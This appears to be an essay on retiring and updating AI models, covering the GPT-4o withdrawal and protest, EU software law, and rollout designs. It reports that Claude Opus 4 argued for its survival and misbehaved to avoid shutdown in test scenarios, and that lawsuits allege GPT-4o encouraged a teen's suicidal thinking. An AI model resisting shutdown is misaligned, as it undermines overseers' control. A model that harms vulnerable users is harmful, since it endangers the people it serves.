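When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Paying users kept access until February 13, 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that by then only 0.1% of users chose it on any given day. With hundreds of millions of users on the service, that could still be several hundred thousand people.

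People protested both withdrawals online under the tag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model, such as companionship, about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6.3% did both. Many writers also objected to losing the choice itself. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

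A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted about 57,400 posts by theme and found a wider range of complaints. Posts about experiences with GPT-4o, which included practical help and creative work as well as companionship, made up 14.9%. Posts about organising the protest made up 10.9%, and posts about users' rights and the limits of a provider's power made up 9.7%. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes similar expressions of loss in Japanese and English. These studies describe people who posted, so they cannot show how most users of GPT-4o felt.

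Researchers disagree about how seriously to take the protest over the loss of GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, treats the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a reasoned judgement that the new models were worse. It also reports a concern that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its replacement. But someone who used GPT-4o to run a small business and lost it without notice had reason to complain even without any emotional attachment to it.

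Meanwhile, families were blaming the same model for relatives' deaths. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide that April at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Seven more suits followed in California that November, four of them over deaths. OpenAI denies responsibility. In the Raine case it has argued that Adam broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. No court has decided whether GPT-4o caused any of the deaths.

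A suit filed in January 2026 concerns a Colorado man who died in late 2025, after OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back. If the allegations are true, giving in to the protest contributed to his death. Yet OpenAI attributed the model's final withdrawal to low usage and better successors, and kept it available to businesses through its API. If OpenAI believed the model was dangerous, it should have said so and restricted API access too. If it did not believe this, it had a weak safety case for overruling adults who preferred the model.

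OpenAI had a milder option than removing GPT-4o. In September 2025 it began passing some sensitive messages from GPT-4o users to a more cautious model, one message at a time. Many of the same users disliked that too, but it targeted the dangerous conversations and left the rest alone. Complete removal may also push users to less safe alternatives. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some were making their own replacements, over which OpenAI would have less influence.

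Some people object to retirement for the model's sake. Anthropic accepts that models might have morally relevant preferences about being replaced, though it calls this the most speculative of its concerns. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival and, when it had no other option, misbehaved to avoid shutdown. Anthropic has pledged to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview each model before retiring it. A provider can block an answer without deleting the model, so this objection doesn't justify leaving wrong doses in place.

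### What European law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, takes a middle course between forcing updates and leaving them to users. Where suitable, makers must turn on automatic security updates by default, give users an easy way to opt out, tell them when updates are available, and let them postpone installation for a time. According to Recital 56, the default does not suit products for professional networks or industrial sites, where an automatic update could interrupt operations. A factory would instead be notified of an update and decide whether to install it.

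A maker that releases a substantially modified version of its software may stop fixing security flaws in older versions only if their users can get the latest one free of charge and without extra costs to adapt the hardware and software around it. Makers must also supply security fixes separately from new features where that is technically feasible. Applied to AI, these rules would prevent a provider from making users pay more to get a fix, but it would be unclear whether retesting prompts counts as adapting the surrounding software.

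The Act's main duties start on December 11, 2027, but since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The Act covers remote computing only if a product needs it to work and the product's maker designed it or is responsible for its design, so OpenAI's servers would probably count as part of the ChatGPT phone app. A model sold on its own through an API is a cloud service, which a different EU security law regulates. The Act also excludes medical devices that have their own EU rules, and it concerns weaknesses that attackers can exploit, so it would not require a fix for the pharmacy's wrong doses.

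Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive separately protects consumers when a supplier changes a service beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it, and the supplier must explain the change clearly and make it at no extra cost to the consumer. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the consumer can end the contract free of charge within 30 days. Someone who paid €240 for a year and left after five months could recover €140.

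The consumer loses this right if the supplier lets them keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still meets the contract's standards. A supplier therefore cannot satisfy Article 19 by leaving people on a version that no longer meets those standards. The article also does not stop a supplier from imposing a necessary safety fix.

GPT-4o's users might struggle to rely on the article. Recital 75 requires an objective test of whether a change makes the service worse, based on what is normal for services of that type, so a court might give little weight to one person's attachment to a model's manner. Even if the users succeeded, they would get a refund rather than the old model. The article also protects only consumers, so it doesn't cover the hospital, the pharmacy or a researcher working for a university.

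### Five designs and four users

Four users show where each design works. A private adult talks to an old chatbot version every evening. A hospital summarises patients' notes with a hosted model and needs three months to check a new model. A researcher is using an old snapshot to repeat a published experiment. The pharmacy chain has just received a clear warning about wrong doses.

| Design | Private adult | Hospital | Researcher | Pharmacy chain |
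|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old version expires 30 days after a danger warning | Has time to adjust | Too short for its checks | Loses the experiment | Would probably have avoided the day-40 injury |
| Updates reach 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone | Could volunteer to go first | Should go late | Still loses the old version | Keeps giving wrong doses while it waits |
| The provider updates a filter and leaves the weights alone | Keeps the familiar model but loses some answers | Keeps the model it checked but must test the filter | Needs a record of every change | Stops most wrong doses within days |
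| Users may refuse if they have insurance or other safeguards | Can rarely get insurance | Can have clinicians check the output | Can keep the work away from the public | Can use a pharmacist; insurance alone is not enough |
| Users may refuse if they pay | Can refuse only if able to afford it | Can pay without being careful | May need a discount | Can pay and leave the danger in place |

### Pins that expire

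OpenAI already offers a version of this. According to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, workspaces can switch on older models for a limited transition period. A safety rule would need a shorter limit that starts when the provider warns of a danger. In the earlier example, where expected harm is €3,000 a day, a 30-day limit would cut the pharmacy's total from €270,000 over 90 days to €90,000, which is still far too much to accept without a filter.

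The hospital could ask for an extension if its clinicians checked every summary in the meantime. The researcher needs a snapshot that never expires, so the provider should move it into a restricted archive that can't serve the public. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights would make this possible, and *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* says the company hopes to make past models publicly available again someday. Until it does, the researcher can't use the preserved model.

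The provider also has to decide whether requests to the old model will fail or be rerouted to a new one after the shutdown. In Kim's study, most developers switched only after the old model had stopped working, so many deployers would not be ready. An outage is safer for the pharmacy, because a pharmacist can take over and nobody gets advice from an untested model. Rerouting is better for the adult using an app privately, provided the app says plainly that the model has changed.

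### Staged release

After the outage, CrowdStrike promised to release its rapid files in stages and give customers control over when and where they arrived. Delta's complaint gives the example of a release to 1% of machines, then 10%, then all of them. If the faulty file had reached only 1% of the roughly 8.5 million computers it crashed, about 85,000 would have failed. That would still have been serious, but airlines and hospitals could probably have kept working.

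Releasing an update in stages works well for faults that people notice, such as a computer crash, but a wrong dose may look exactly like a right one. Suppose a new version gives a dangerous dose in 1 of every 1,000 answers. Reviewers who check 500 answers from the first group of users have only a 39% chance of finding one, and would need to check about 3,000 to raise that chance to 95%. The provider therefore has to pay for checks during each stage, because waiting a few days for complaints would reveal little.

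Some users also have to receive the update first. A provider could offer discounts to volunteers whose use of the model is low-risk, such as the private adult who asks it for recipes. Putting the pharmacy in the last group would protect it from new faults but leave it exposed to the known fault during a 14-day rollout, at an expected cost of €42,000.

### A filter that changes while the weights stay fixed

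This is the best single design for the pharmacy's fault because it stops most wrong doses within days and leaves the translation service, the recipe app and the hospital's summaries on the model they tested. It also fits the Cyber Resilience Act, which favors fixes without new features.

CrowdStrike's faulty file shows how the design can go wrong. The company strictly controlled versions of its program, but the file went out through a faster channel that bypassed those controls. A provider's safety filter needs its own version number, a staged release, which might take hours instead of weeks, and a quick way to undo an update. Customers should get a notice even when the provider cannot wait for their consent. The hospital should also know what happens when the filter fails. Staff need another way to read the notes if the filter blocks every answer, and they need to know if it has stopped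 working and is letting everything through.

A researcher's results may change when the provider changes its filter, even though the model snapshot's name stays the same. A log of filter versions would explain the difference, and a research account without the filter would avoid it. The provider could reasonably restrict such accounts to people who agree not to show the answers to the public.

### Refusal with proof of insurance or safeguards

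A provider or a legislature could let deployers refuse an update if they prove that they can compensate anyone the old version hurts. This only partly answers the complaint that refusal puts the risk on strangers, because insurance pays for harm such as an overdose but does not prevent it.

Insurers may also dispute claims. United Airlines says that seven insurers paid their shares of its losses from the CrowdStrike outage and that an eighth, Homesite, refused to pay $5 million (*United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim*, Insurance Business, 2026). A cyber insurer has replied that others had already compensated United in full (*United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*, Law360). An airline can afford to argue over a claim two years later, but an injured pharmacy customer often cannot. A useful rule would require a policy that covers bodily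 injury, names the old version, and pays the victim before the companies settle their dispute.

Proof of other safeguards is more valuable where people's health is at stake. The hospital could show that a clinician reads every summary, and the pharmacy that a pharmacist answers every dosage question. The provider could help confirm the pharmacy's claim from the requests it receives, since dosage questions should stop reaching the old snapshot. The researcher could show that nobody outside the laboratory sees the answers. The private adult should not need insurance to take a risk that falls only on them, but a provider that knows a user is in crisis has good reason to step in.

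### Charging for control

August, Dao and Kim (2019), in *Market Segmentation and Software Security*, model a vendor that charges more for the right to decide when to install patches and gives a discount to users who accept automatic updates. As in August and Tunca's earlier model, users who don't install patches put other users at risk and ignore that risk when they choose.

Suppose a firm expects to lose $20 if it never patches, $25 if it accepts automatic updates (because they sometimes break its software), and $50 if it tests and installs each patch itself. When control is free, the firm keeps it and never patches. If the vendor takes $10 off the price for accepting automatic updates, their net cost falls to $15, so the firm accepts them. A bank that would lose thousands from a broken system gives up the discount to keep control, and it has enough at stake to install the patches itself.

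August, Dao and Kim's main result is that the right price can greatly reduce the number of unpatched users while raising the vendor's profit. Society as a whole does not always gain. When automatic updates are only a small burden on users, the vendor's pricing can push some people out of the market and lead others to choose badly. Society gains when the policy brings in many automatic updaters where there were few, or greatly reduces the work of patching for the users who value the software most.

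OpenAI already offers something similar, letting some customers pay for dedicated capacity to keep a retired model. Like August and Tunca's model, this arrangement fits the pharmacy poorly, because the chain's customers bear much of the harm. A fee of €5,000 a month is small beside €90,000 of expected harm, and it gives the provider a reason to keep selling a version it knows is dangerous. Charging to keep an old version makes sense when the update is an ordinary new version, because the customer is mostly paying for its own convenience. The provider could waive the fee while the hospital completes its checks, so that the hospital isn't penalised for being careful.
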